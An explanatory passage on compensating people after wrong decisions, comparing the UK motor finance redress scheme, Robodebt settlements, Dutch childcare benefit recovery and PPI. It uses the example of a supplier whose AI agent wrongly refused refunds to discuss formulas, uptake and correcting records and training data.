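| Period | Average APR with discretionary commission | Average APR without it |
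|---|---|---|
| April 2007 to March 2014 | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| April 2014 to March 2025 | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The gap is 39% of the higher rate in the first period and 13% in the second. The two groups of borrowers may have differed in other ways, such as their credit history, so neither percentage is an estimate of loss. For the earlier period, the FCA chose 21%, which is about halfway between 17% and 26%, the reduction that would on average give customers back their whole commission. It did not try to derive the figure from the gap in that period. Using 21% instead of 17% adds £31 to the average payment for the earlier period.

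### What the caps do

For example, two customers' lenders might each have paid £1,000 in commission. The first customer has an estimated loss of £700, so the average of the commission and the loss is £850. The second has an estimated loss of £1,100, so the average is £1,050, but the scheme caps the hybrid remedy at 90% of the commission plus interest, which reduces the payment to £900. These figures leave out interest and the other caps.

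The first customer gets £150 more than the estimated loss, and the second gets £200 less. With a £1,000 commission, the cap applies whenever the estimated loss is above £800, so customers with estimated losses of £900 and £2,000 would both get £900.

The FCA set the cap so that people in the hybrid group would not do better than those in the 90,000 most serious cases. This keeps the categories in order of seriousness, but it has little to do with restoring what each customer lost, since a customer with a modest commission may still have paid a lot of extra interest.

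Two other caps relate to what the loan cost. One limits redress to the difference between what the customer paid and what they would have paid at a rate that only 5% of the market could get. For 2016 that rate was 2.9%, excluding interest-free loans, so a customer who paid 2.9% or less gets nothing. Across all years, this cap reduces redress to zero for about 64,000 agreements. Redress rises gradually above the threshold. A customer who borrowed £10,000 over four years at 3.0% could get at most about £21 plus interest. The last cap is the total the customer paid for the credit.

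Together, the caps reduce about one in three hybrid payments. To save work, a lender can offer a customer the amount of any one cap without calculating the other two, according to the FCA's *Further information for firms on the Motor Finance Compensation Scheme* (2026). The customer may then get more than the full calculation would have given.

### Interest over many years

The interest rate made little difference to the supplier's customer, who waited a year, but it matters much more for old car loans. The scheme pays simple interest at the Bank of England's average base rate for each year plus one percentage point, with a minimum of 3%. This gives 3% for every year from 2009 to 2022, and between 4.49% and 6.11% from 2023 to 2026.

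If a lender repays a £1,000 commission at the end of 2026 on an agreement made on 1 January 2010, interest at the scheme's rates comes to £605. At 8%, the rate in an earlier ombudsman decision that the High Court upheld, it would be £1,360. The choice of rate affects this customer's payment more than a change of several points in the APR adjustment would.

Interest on the commission runs from the day of the agreement, but interest on the estimated loss runs from each monthly overpayment, because the customer lost that money month by month. If a lender takes more than a month to pay after a customer accepts, it owes interest of 8% a year on the redress from then on.

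### Debts, earlier refunds and missing records

Many of the affected customers owe the supplier money, since the mistaken rule affected people who had missed payments. The supplier may want to deduct those arrears from the refund. The motor finance rules allow a lender to do this only with undisputed debts under the same agreement. The lender must cancel the deduction if the customer shows that it would leave them unable to pay for essentials such as rent, council tax or energy. The supplier could adopt the same rule, because a customer who is behind on the rent may need the cash more than a lower energy balance.

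If a lender has already refunded some of the interest, it treats the refund as part of the payment history so it doesn't pay for the same loss twice. It can't deduct the cost of running the scheme.

Where records are missing, the lender first looks for similar customers whose records survive. If it can't find a close enough match, it uses the median APR or commission for loans from the same dealer in the same year. A lender that estimates missing commissions another way must make sure that its method doesn't systematically leave customers worse off than the median would. About half of the customers with missing records will have had a commission above the median, so using the median doesn't favour customers.

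### The challenges from both sides

The consumer organisation Consumer Voice and three lenders have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal. The lenders are CA Auto Finance, Mercedes-Benz Financial Services and Volkswagen Financial Services (FCA, 2026).

Consumer Voice wants larger payments. Its *Statement of Facts and Grounds* argues that the FCA gave too little weight to protecting consumers, wrongly limited full repayment to cases like Johnson's, and set flat APR adjustments without adequate evidence. It also objects to the interest rate and to denying customers any chance to show that they deserve a higher one. It estimates that the scheme will underpay customers by at least £4.6 billion, compared with the FCA's baseline case plus 8% interest. Repaying every commission in full with 8% interest would cost £10.1 billion more than the scheme.

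The lenders argue that the scheme is too generous. As the FCA summarises their case, Volkswagen and CA Auto Finance object that the scheme presumes a loss, so it will pay some customers who lost nothing. They say that Johnson's case depended on its own facts and that the caps are unrelated to real losses. Mercedes argues that the adjustment is too high for lenders owned by car manufacturers. Volkswagen adds that the FCA ignored partial subsidies, such as a manufacturer's contribution to the buyer's deposit or a reduced interest rate.

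The FCA answers that Parliament gave it the power to decide what redress is just, and that it did not have to put each customer where they would have been without the failure. It points to Johnson's case, in which the Supreme Court awarded the whole commission. Consumer Voice says the dealer in that case had not used its discretion to raise Johnson's rate. The FCA accepts that other methods might match some customers' real losses more closely. But it says a more exact scheme could pay out less, because it would be slower and harder to use, and some people would give up.

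This is a good argument for using a formula, but it does not show that 17% is the right number. Opposition from both sides does not show that the FCA found the right balance either, since Consumer Voice and the lenders could each be right about different customers. The tribunal will decide only whether the FCA acted lawfully and rationally, so the FCA could win even if a better formula exists.

The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on 1 July 2026, on terms the FCA had agreed with all four challengers (FCA, *PS26/3*, 2026). Lenders do not have to calculate or pay redress under the suspended rules. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* reports that the tribunal moved the hearing to allow for expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations. The hearing is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders need not pay until it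 ends (Wraight, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, 2026).

### The error of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the FCA announced that, while preparing its response to the legal challenges, it had found errors in the data behind the 17% adjustment. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) explains that the data put some loan agreements in the wrong category. *FCA in dock after admitting errors in motor finance redress scheme* (Rose, 2026) quotes the FCA's early estimate that the correct figure is within one percentage point of 17% and that the average effect is less than £10 per agreement.

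Misclassified loans can distort this kind of comparison even if every interest rate is correct. The average APRs since 2014 are 10.5% with discretionary commission and 9.1% without. If those were the true averages but one loan in ten in each recorded group belonged in the other, the recorded averages would be 10.36% and 9.24%, and the gap would shrink from 1.4 percentage points to 1.12. Random mistakes make the two groups look more alike, so the estimated loss is too low. Mistakes that follow a pattern could push the estimate either way.

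Consumer Voice told Rose that early indications suggest 17% is too low even on the FCA's own method. It also said the FCA had not explained whether lenders must reconsider letters telling customers they have no eligible claim. Volkswagen said the errors affect a foundational dataset and an unknown number of agreements. The FCA was still assessing the effect when it made the announcement.

### Versions, sensitivity tests and top-ups

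The FCA's estimate of less than £10 is plausible. For the buyer who borrowed £10,000 at 10% with a £600 commission, the result changes with the adjustment as follows:

| Reduction in APR | Adjusted APR | Estimated loss | Redress before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8.4% | £366 | £483 |
| 17% | 8.3% | £388 | £494 |
| 18% | 8.2% | £411 | £505 |
| 21% | 7.9% | £478 | £539 |
| 26% | 7.4% | £591 | £540, because of the 90% cap |

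A full point changes this buyer's redress by about £11, and many customers whose payments are capped would see no change. But even a £5 error on each of 9 million agreements would total £45 million.

This table is a simple sensitivity test, which shows how much the answer depends on each input. An organisation should run one on real cases of different sizes before it pays anybody, so that it can spend its time checking the inputs that matter most. For old car loans, the test would show that the interest rate should be checked at least as carefully as the last percentage point of the APR adjustment.

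An average can also hide a serious error for a few people. Suppose the supplier uses a formula to pay about 6,000 customers whose records are missing, giving £150 to homes with gas heating and £300 to homes with electric heating. A data fault puts 400 electric homes on the gas list. The average underpayment across the 6,000 customers is only £10, but those 400 customers each receive £150 too little. The supplier should therefore report the largest errors and the number of people affected by them, as well as the average.

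When an organisation corrects a formula, it has to know which version it used for each customer. For each payment, it should save the version number, the customer's data, the interest rates, any assumptions and the result. If it later finds a mistake, it can run the corrected version on the saved data and list everyone whose amount has changed. If an AI agent handles the calculations, it should run them through a fixed, tested program, because its own answers can vary.

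The supplier also needs a way to top up payments it has already made. On 3 November 2026, while the legal challenge was still undecided, Barclays announced early offers to some customers who had complained, using the scheme's formula. *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA had approved of early offers that match the scheme, but that customers who accept one give up any further claim. Three weeks after Barclays' announcement, the FCA disclosed its error and asked Barclays to pause the offers (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). If the adjustment goes up, customers who accepted early may have no right to the difference.

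The supplier can avoid this by promising in each payment letter to add money automatically if it later finds that its formula set the payment too low, and not to ask for money back if the formula set it too high. It already has the customer's bank details, so a top-up should cost little to send.

### Average losses or individual calculation

Whether a person gains from a formula depends mostly on how far their loss is from the average. Suppose two buyers each have a £10,000 loan at 10%, with a £600 commission. The dealer could have offered the first buyer 7% and the second 9.5%, and each would have got the lower rate if they had known about the commission. The first buyer lost £680 and the second £115.

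Under the scheme, the first buyer's estimated loss is still £388, which gives redress of £494, or £186 too little. The second buyer's estimated loss is £115, because the rules don't let the adjusted rate fall below the lowest rate the dealer could have charged. Averaging this with the commission gives redress of £357, or £242 too much. Evidence about the dealer's lowest rate can therefore reduce but not increase a customer's estimated loss. An organisation aiming for restoration should let such evidence work in both directions, or only in the customer's favour.

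Calculating compensation individually would give both buyers the right amount if the dealer's records survived and somebody examined them, but doing this for millions of loans is expensive. The FCA expects lenders to spend £1.6 billion running the scheme even with a formula, or about £176 for each agreement they compensate. It estimates that handling complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

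| | Average-loss formula | Individual calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Person who lost more than average | Gets too little | Gets the full loss, if the evidence survives |
| Person who lost less than average | Gets more than they lost | Gets only what they lost |
| Person with no records or no time to argue | Gets the same as others | May get nothing |
| Organisation | Has lower costs and a predictable total, but pays some people who lost little | Pays only for proven losses, but spends far more on finding them |

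Some people with large losses will do better in court. Kevin Durkin, a lawyer who acts for claimants, told Rose his clients were receiving an average of £1,800 through the courts, compared with £829 under the scheme. These averages are not directly comparable, because people with stronger claims are more likely to sue, and a lawyer may take a share of the award. Still, the gap suggests some customers should get advice before accepting a final payment.

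A formula, like a category payment, can be combined with individual checks of the largest claims. The FCA excludes the largest 0.5% of loans each year because they don't suit a mass scheme, but those customers can still complain to the lender or the ombudsman.

The case for averages is weaker when an AI agent made the decisions and the organisation kept good records. If an agent set each customer's price by applying a mistaken formula to stored data, the organisation can apply the correct formula to the same data and calculate each person's loss at almost no cost per case. It still needs averages if the data are gone, or if the agent negotiated with customers and nobody can tell what they would have agreed to under the correct rule.

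## Compensating for harm beyond the wrong amount

A refund with interest returns the money a person should have had, but it does not compensate for consequential harm, meaning harm a wrong decision causes beyond the sum wrongly taken or withheld. A customer who needed the £180 might have borrowed it at a high rate, missed a card payment while repaying the loan, and then paid more for credit for years.

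In September 2017, a debt collector withdrew A$11,571 from Felicity Button's bank account over a Robodebt. According to SBS News' *$548.5 million*, Button found out when her card failed at her baby daughter's medical appointment. She had already spent nearly a year questioning the debt. She later got the money back, but the refund did not make up for the letters or the distress.

Each kind of harm leaves different evidence:

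| Harm | Evidence that may exist | What is hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| New debt | Loan agreement | That the person borrowed because of the decision |
| Damaged credit record | Credit file, later loan offers | What rate a lender would otherwise have offered |
| Lost housing | Rent account, court papers | That the person would have kept the home |
| Illness | Medical records, if the person saw a doctor | What started the illness or made it worse |
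| Time spent contesting | Letters, call logs | What the time was worth |
| Decisions by others | The other organisation's file | That it relied on the wrong decision |

### Cause, remoteness and missing evidence

Suppose a landlord evicts any tenant who owes £1,000 or more in rent. One of the supplier's customers reaches £1,100 and loses their home. With the refund they would have owed £920, so the refusal caused the eviction. Another customer owes £2,500. The refund would have reduced this only to £2,320, so the landlord would have evicted them anyway.

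Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the fault, and on that test only the first customer has a claim. An organisation can choose a more generous test, such as whether its mistake materially contributed to the loss, which might cover the second customer too.

Some losses are too remote to compensate even when their cause is clear, usually because nobody could reasonably have foreseen them. The supplier could foresee that a customer without a refund might fall behind on rent, but hardly that another would miss the chance to buy a share that later tripled in price.

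The people who suffered most may also have the least proof. Someone who couldn't afford a doctor has no medical record of the illness, and someone who lost their home may have lost their papers with it.

An organisation can pay everyone a fixed sum, pay in bands based on the severity of the harm, or assess each person's loss individually. Bands reflect serious losses better than a fixed sum and need less evidence than individual assessment, but two people in the same band may have lost very different amounts.

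The supplier can assign many of the bands itself, because it caused some of the further harm directly and has records of whom it affected. It might pay £50 to each person it wrongly refused, £150 if it also sent their debt to a collector, and £500 if it reported them to a credit agency. It would then need to assess people individually mainly for lost homes, illness and other harm that its records don't show.

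### What the Royal Commission added to the Robodebt case

The first Robodebt settlement paid people interest on the money they had been without. The Royal Commission later revealed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement.

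In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department raised concerns that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

These documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To win, the claimants would have had to prove that officials acted unlawfully in their public role, caused damage, and either knew the conduct was unlawful and likely to cause harm or were recklessly indifferent to both. Beach thought this claim hard to prove in general, but stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme continued although its problems were apparent. A private company such as the supplier could not face this claim, because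 it applies only to public officers.

Two members of the original class sought permission to appeal in September 2024. The government agreed to a new settlement a year later, without admitting liability, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The settlement means no court will decide whether the officials committed misfeasance. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law, told SBS News that the government was paying to avoid a public trial.

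The settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for running the scheme and up to $13.5 million in legal costs. The company that financed the case gets $35 million of the compensation money, about half of the $71.25 million it asked for. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company is challenging the $35 million figure.

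After this and some smaller deductions, about $440 million remains. AAP News says roughly 125,000 people will share the money, which works out to about $3,500 each on average. If the company won the full amount it asked for, the average would fall by about $290. Any money left over goes back to the government.

### A fixed payment or an individual claim

Most people who registered can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The amount of the fixed payment depends on what happened to their debt:

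| Situation | Fixed payment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The debt rested wholly on averaging and the person paid at least some of it, or they paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed | $1,750 | None |
| The person paid nothing, or no more than the recalculated debt | $1,000 | Proof of some further loss |
| The agency used income details that the person sent in, and never raised an averaged debt | None, and no individual claim | Not applicable |
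| The person has a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, and a Robodebt contributed to that death | None, but can make an individual claim | Proof of the relationship, the cause of death and the illness |

Through an individual assessment, a claimant can receive uncapped compensation for further financial loss, up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. The claimant can also receive aggravated damages, which compensate for conduct that made the harm worse. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* requires the claimant to show that a Robodebt probably contributed materially to the loss. Claimants must support injury claims with material from a medical practitioner. The scheme does not pay twice for the same harm.

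One person objected that people who had been too poor to seek medical help would struggle to produce this evidence. Beach expected Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, to take missing documents into account. How well this works will depend on the assessors.

Having to choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment may leave some people undercompensated. Suppose someone lost $3,000 because of the debt but has only an even chance of proving it. If a failed claim paid nothing, an individual assessment would pay $1,500 on average and take much longer than a fixed payment of $1,750. It would be sensible to take the fixed payment, which covers 58% of the loss.

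Beach cited estimates that the firm would make all the fixed payments by February 2027 and all the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual ones. It does not give the number of payments made so far. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for compensation.

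The fixed pot of money probably lengthens the wait. If the individual claims add up to more than the money available, the firm has to reduce them all in proportion, so it can't be sure how much to pay the first person until it has assessed the last claim. Beach expected people to get close to 100% of their assessed loss. If the supplier didn't cap the total, it could pay each claim as soon as it had assessed it.

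Compensation can also cause a new loss if it counts as income and reduces a person's benefits. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promises that the payments will not count towards benefit income tests and that the government will not use its usual powers to recover part of them. Parliament passed a bill for this purpose in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

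### The Dutch flat payment of €30,000

The Netherlands has tried a much larger flat sum. Dutch tax officials had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefit. Some officials stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, cut it at the slightest irregularity, or demanded too many documents. These are among the criteria for recognising victims in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister responsible for the recovery operation. If officials reduced a parent's benefit to zero, the parent could have to repay everything they had received for the year.

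Parents the government recognises as victims get at least €30,000. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, explains how an award can exceed that minimum. For financial harm, a parent gets 25% of the amount they wrongly lost. For other harm, they get €500 for each half-year from the first bad news about the benefit to the date of the assessment decision.

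If a parent wrongly lost €8,000 and the problems lasted ten years, the two sums are €2,000 and €10,000. Adding the €8,000 brings the total to €20,000, and the minimum raises it by half, to €30,000. The formula does not take into account what happened to the family, so a parent who lost a home would get the same as one who did not.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. It had paid 43,301 of them at least €30,000 each. Awards averaged about €40,400 and totalled roughly €1.8 billion, excluding the cost of running the operation and payments for additional losses.

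The flat payment was supposed to be quick. A parent could get it after a first check, before a full assessment, but officials finished the first checks only at the end of 2024 and nearly all the full assessments a year later. The first check also missed about 14,740 parents, a third of all those eventually recognised as victims, who were recognised only after the full assessment.

Officials may also have compensated many parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that help for real victims had slowed as a result.

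Palmen calls this account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who lost their benefit because they supposedly had not answered officials' letters. The government often could not show that it had sent the letters. Records of outgoing post have since become available, but Palmen argues that they show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Officials would have to repeat the full assessments to find out how many recognitions were wrong. Palmen refuses to put parents through that, and they may keep the money.

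### Losses beyond the Dutch flat payment

Parents who lost more than their award can claim for additional loss. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 had done so, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected the total to reach about 26,000. Claims originally went through an expert committee on actual loss, which the government estimated would have needed another 10 to 20 years to clear the queue.

In January 2025, a committee led by Van Dam advised the Dutch government to use two simpler compensation routes that share one set of standard amounts, according to a letter published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). A separate calculation is available for complicated losses.

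| Route | How it works | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SGH, an independent foundation | Parents tell their story, and the foundation works out a sum from it | About 7,250 claims in progress in July, with about 300 completed a month by September |
| MijnHerstel, a government website | Parents report their losses online | About 2,300 sign-ups by July, more than 500 cases handled and about 75 agreements signed |
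| Individual calculation | Parents show what caused the loss and how large it was | Opened in the summer for cases such as lost income, a lost home or business losses |

Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer in a month. SGH needs to complete at least 675 claims a month to have a chance of meeting the government's target of the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the claims it had in July would alone take two years. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of written questions from a member of parliament, cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim.

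The Algemene Rekenkamer, which audits the Dutch government, called the handling of additional loss worrying in its report on 2024. In June 2026, the country's highest administrative court concluded that fining the government for late decisions no longer made it decide faster. Palmen accepted that the system had been unable to handle so many parents and had not complied with the law. The operation also takes up a lot of staff while the ministry still has to collect taxes and pay benefits every day, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026).

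The harm also reached people who had never claimed the benefit. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. If other courts follow the ruling, which was published on 25 November 2026, the government may face claims from many people it had not counted as victims of the original decisions.

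### Does a quick flat sum followed by assessment work?

A flat sum is meant to give everyone some money quickly, with individual assessment then adding more for people who lost more. The Dutch experience shows how this can fail. If 26,000 of the 43,753 recognised parents claim additional loss, the first payment will have settled the claims of only about four in ten.

The share of people who ask for an assessment largely determines how long the second stage takes. Suppose the supplier pays £50 to each of the 15,000 people it has identified and then invites claims for further harm. Five assessors each work 1,500 hours a year, and each claim takes ten hours, so they can decide 750 claims a year. If 5% of the customers claim, the work takes a year. If 59% claim, as in the Netherlands, it takes almost 12 years.

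A larger flat sum covers more people's losses in full, which should reduce further claims. But it also makes each mistaken payment more expensive and gives people who weren't harmed more reason to apply. At €30,000, the government could hardly pay without checking who was a victim, which took years. The supplier can pay £50 immediately because a database query has already found most of the people it owes.

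Paying a flat sum and then assessing further claims is therefore most likely to work when existing records identify the people harmed and most losses are small. The organisation should estimate how many further claims it will receive before it promises to assess them. The supplier could ask 200 randomly chosen customers how the refusal affected them, and use the answers to set its payment bands and decide how many assessors to hire. If many customers report the same kind of loss, it can add a band for that loss so that they don't have to wait for an individual assessment.

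Dutch parents keep the flat sum and can claim more, whereas claimants in Australia's Robodebt scheme must choose one route. The Dutch arrangement is better for people who need money now but have a larger loss to prove. The supplier could copy it and deduct the first £50 only if a later award covers the same harm.

### Remedies other than money

Paying compensation leaves any damaging record in place. If the supplier told a credit agency about an unpaid bill that the refund would have cleared, it should have the entry deleted. If the entry were only marked as paid, lenders could still think the customer had paid late. Similarly, anyone who later reads the note "fraud suspicion cleared" will learn that the customer was once suspected of fraud. The supplier can remove the flag from working systems and keep one restricted copy for the review.

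Article 19 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The UK has a similar rule. In a useful notice, the organisation identifies the record, gives the correct information and asks the recipient to reconsider any decision based on the old version. The customer should get a copy to show to a lender or landlord who never received one.

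Some harm can be put right only by another organisation. Dutch families had hoped for a review of the cases in which authorities removed children from affected homes, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the promised review will not go ahead for now. The authorities cannot tell how often a wrong benefit decision contributed to a removal unless they reopen the files, though a wrong decision does not by itself show that the child should have stayed at home.

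The Dutch government also pauses debt collection for a year and helps with debts. But it can't force foreign creditors to stop collecting, and other countries may reduce a parent's benefits because of the compensation. Municipalities offer parents wider practical support. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, describes a bill that would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly.

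People may also want someone to acknowledge what happened. The first Robodebt settlement included court declarations that some of the government's decisions were not validly made, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In the Netherlands, a personal caseworker apologises to parents on the government's behalf and explains in writing what went wrong in each year. The Ministerie van Financiën reports that parents rate this contact well in its surveys.

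In its apology, the supplier should say that it used the wrong rule and that the customer did nothing to cause the refusal. A named manager should sign the apology, and the customer should receive it whether or not they accept an offer.

### Tracing wrong outputs into other systems

To correct a wrong refusal everywhere, the supplier has to know where the information went. For the 15,000 refusals it has found to be wrong, it could work in this order:

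1. List everything that receives the agent's outputs, using its logs of calls to other software, scheduled data transfers, staff reports and contracts with outside firms.
2. Search each system for the case number, then for the customer's number and the date, because some copies will have lost the case number.
3. Separate direct copies from scores calculated from them and from decisions that relied on either.
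4. Correct the original record first, then the copies. Recalculate the scores and decide the later cases again.
5. Repeat the search after the next data transfer, in case an old file has restored the error.

An AI agent makes the second step harder because it writes in ordinary language. After refusing a refund, the supplier's agent might add a note that the customer has "a poor payment record". A second agent might shorten this to "high-risk customer" when it summarises the account. A search for the word "refund" would find neither. Staff can instead have an AI system search every note written about these customers since the refusal for unfavourable descriptions. They can then check a random sample of the notes it didn't flag.

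Deleting a note may not be enough either. Many agents find information through a separate search index that holds its own copy of the text, so the supplier has to rebuild the index too. It should also check any memory the agent keeps between conversations.

### Wrong decisions in training data

The supplier may have used its old decisions to train a new model. It estimates that about 21,000 of the 200,000 decisions, or about 10%, were wrong refusals, including those with missing records. Nearly all of these errors concern customers with one or two missed payments, and the old agent refused almost everyone in that group. The new model could therefore learn the mistaken rule from the examples, even if nobody writes it in a prompt. The same error rate might look tolerable in training data if the errors were random.

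The supplier should keep the wrongly decided cases in the training data and replace each wrong refusal with the correct decision. If it deleted them, the new model would see very few customers with one or two missed payments, and most of those left might be people the supplier was right to refuse for other reasons. The supplier should also correct test questions, example answers and any artificial cases generated from the old decisions.

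Correcting the data does not change a model that was already trained on it. The supplier should retrain any such model of its own from a version that predates the faulty data, which is usually practical if the model is small. If an outside vendor used the supplier's logs to train a large model, retraining may be impractical, but the supplier can ask what data the vendor used and test the resulting model.

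A simple test uses invented requests that are identical except for the number of missed payments. Under the correct rule, the model should treat customers with none, one or two the same way. If it refuses 2% of those with none and 15% of those with one, it has probably learned part of the old rule. The supplier then has to extend its review to every refund decision the new model has made.

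## Reaching people, paying them and hearing disputes

The supplier can now name 15,000 customers it wrongly refused, and it owes them an average of £180 each. Uptake, the share of people entitled to redress who receive it, depends largely on how much they have to do to get it. The table uses invented uptake figures and leaves out interest.

| Route | What the customer has to do | Uptake | Supplier pays | Supplier keeps |
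|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | Nothing, if the supplier has working bank details | 95% | £2.57 million | £0.14 million |
| Invitation | Open a letter, believe it and reply | 40% | £1.08 million | £1.62 million |
| Complaints | Discover the mistake and complain about it | 10% | £0.27 million | £2.43 million |

A firm that can keep unclaimed refunds has a motive to choose a refund process that few people will use. Suppose it owes a former customer £180, and tracing them costs £10. If the firm can keep unclaimed refunds, finding the customer costs it £190. If it has to give unclaimed refunds away, it loses the £180 either way, so finding the customer costs only £10 more. ASIC does not let financial firms keep money they can't return. It also expects them to pay automatically in most cases, and not to make people opt in when they almost certainly qualify.

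### When people have to reply

In the US foreclosure review, only about 12% of eligible borrowers asked for a consultant to check their file. After regulators switched to sending cheques, borrowers cashed about 89 for every 100 people covered. The gap exaggerates the effect of having to ask, because borrowers who saw nothing wrong with their foreclosure had no reason to request a review but could still benefit from cashing a cheque. Still, some people won't ask because they don't know that an error has harmed them. GAO found that borrowers who applied when requests opened waited nearly a year for any news.

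The UK motor finance scheme relies on lenders inviting customers to join. The FCA made the scheme's rules in March 2026, and the tribunal has since suspended parts of them. Under the rules, a lender writes to customers who haven't complained only if it may owe them money or their claim is too old. Customers who want to join then have six months to reply. Customers who hear nothing can complain until 31 August 2027. Lenders don't have to write to everyone or use recorded delivery, which helped to cut the expected cost of running the scheme by more than 40%.

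The FCA first forecast that 85% of eligible customers would take part, then lowered the figure to 75%. That change alone would have reduced expected payments under its original proposals from £8.2 billion to £7.3 billion. Under the final rules, lenders would pay £10 billion if everyone took part, so at 75% uptake they would keep £2.5 billion of that.

### Payment protection insurance

The largest redress exercise in UK history, over payment protection insurance (PPI), depended mainly on complaints. PPI was meant to cover loan or credit card repayments if, for example, the borrower became ill or lost their job. According to the FCA, firms sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. They mis-sold many of these, for instance by selling them to self-employed people who could never have claimed for unemployment, or by implying that borrowers had to buy the insurance to get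 the loan.

A customer complained to the firm that sold the policy. If the firm found that it had seriously failed in the sale and that the customer would not have bought the policy otherwise, it normally refunded the premiums and any loan interest charged on them, and added simple interest of 8% a year. Customers who disagreed with the firm's decision could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms at no charge to consumers.

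A customer could also get money back because of hidden commission. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a lender had treated a borrower named Plevin unfairly by not telling her how much of her premium went on commission. Under FCA rules that took effect in August 2017, firms generally had to refund the part of the commission above 50% of the premium, plus interest.

Suppose a customer paid a single premium of £1,000 ten years ago, without borrowing, and £700 of it was commission. If the firm mis-sold the policy, it owes £1,000 plus £800 in interest. If the sale was sound but the firm hid the commission, it owes £200 plus £160 in interest.

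People had made more than 32.4 million PPI complaints by the time the FCA published its final report on the complaints deadline. Firms had paid redress in over 80% of those where the customer had once held a policy. The FCA puts total payments from January 2011 to December 2019 at £38.3 billion. According to its *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*, it then stopped updating the figures because of the pandemic while firms continued to pay, so the final total is higher.

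### Why firms did not write to every PPI customer

Firms wrote to 5.5 million customers whose sales they considered high-risk, but the FCA decided not to make them write to everyone else. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017) argues that some policies were useful and properly sold. The FCA also had no power to order firms to review the two-thirds of sales made before 2005, and without such reviews firms could send only general letters. In the FCA's experience, people are more likely to respond to a letter that describes their own sale and what went wrong, states a substantial average payment and explains clearly what to do next.

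Consumer groups and claims companies replied that letters had worked before, and that missing addresses for some customers should not stop firms from writing to the others. The FCA said its main concern was the state of firms' records, which it expected would take several years to clean up, rather than cost. Poor records are a stronger argument against writing to everyone than against writing to customers with a current address. The FCA did add letters to about 1.2 million people whose earlier complaints had failed but who might now have a claim over commission. It estimated that these letters would cost £4–5 million, or about £4 each, and that the redress would exceed the cost if around 10% of recipients complained successfully.

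### Claims companies and their fees

Many people paid a claims company to complain for them, although they could have complained themselves for free. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* says these companies made 55% of complaints before the FCA's publicity campaign and 45% during its first ten months. From July 2018, UK law capped their fee for PPI claims at 20% of the redress plus VAT, or 24% in all. A customer due £1,800 could still pay the company £432.

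Claims companies argued that they helped people who would not have complained alone, and some probably did. But in FCA research, some people wrongly thought they had to use one. Others heard from the companies so often that they thought PPI redress was a scam, which put them off complaining. Motor finance customers can use the FCA's scheme for free, but some who don't know this may still pay a claims company.

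### The 2019 deadline and the people who never claimed

The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for PPI complaints and advertised it for two years. The advertising cost an estimated £42.2 million, which the FCA charged to 18 firms. It had surveyed more than 20,000 people and found that many of those who meant to check whether they had a policy had never done so. Consumer groups objected that a deadline would cut off people who didn't know they had bought PPI, and would favour the firms.

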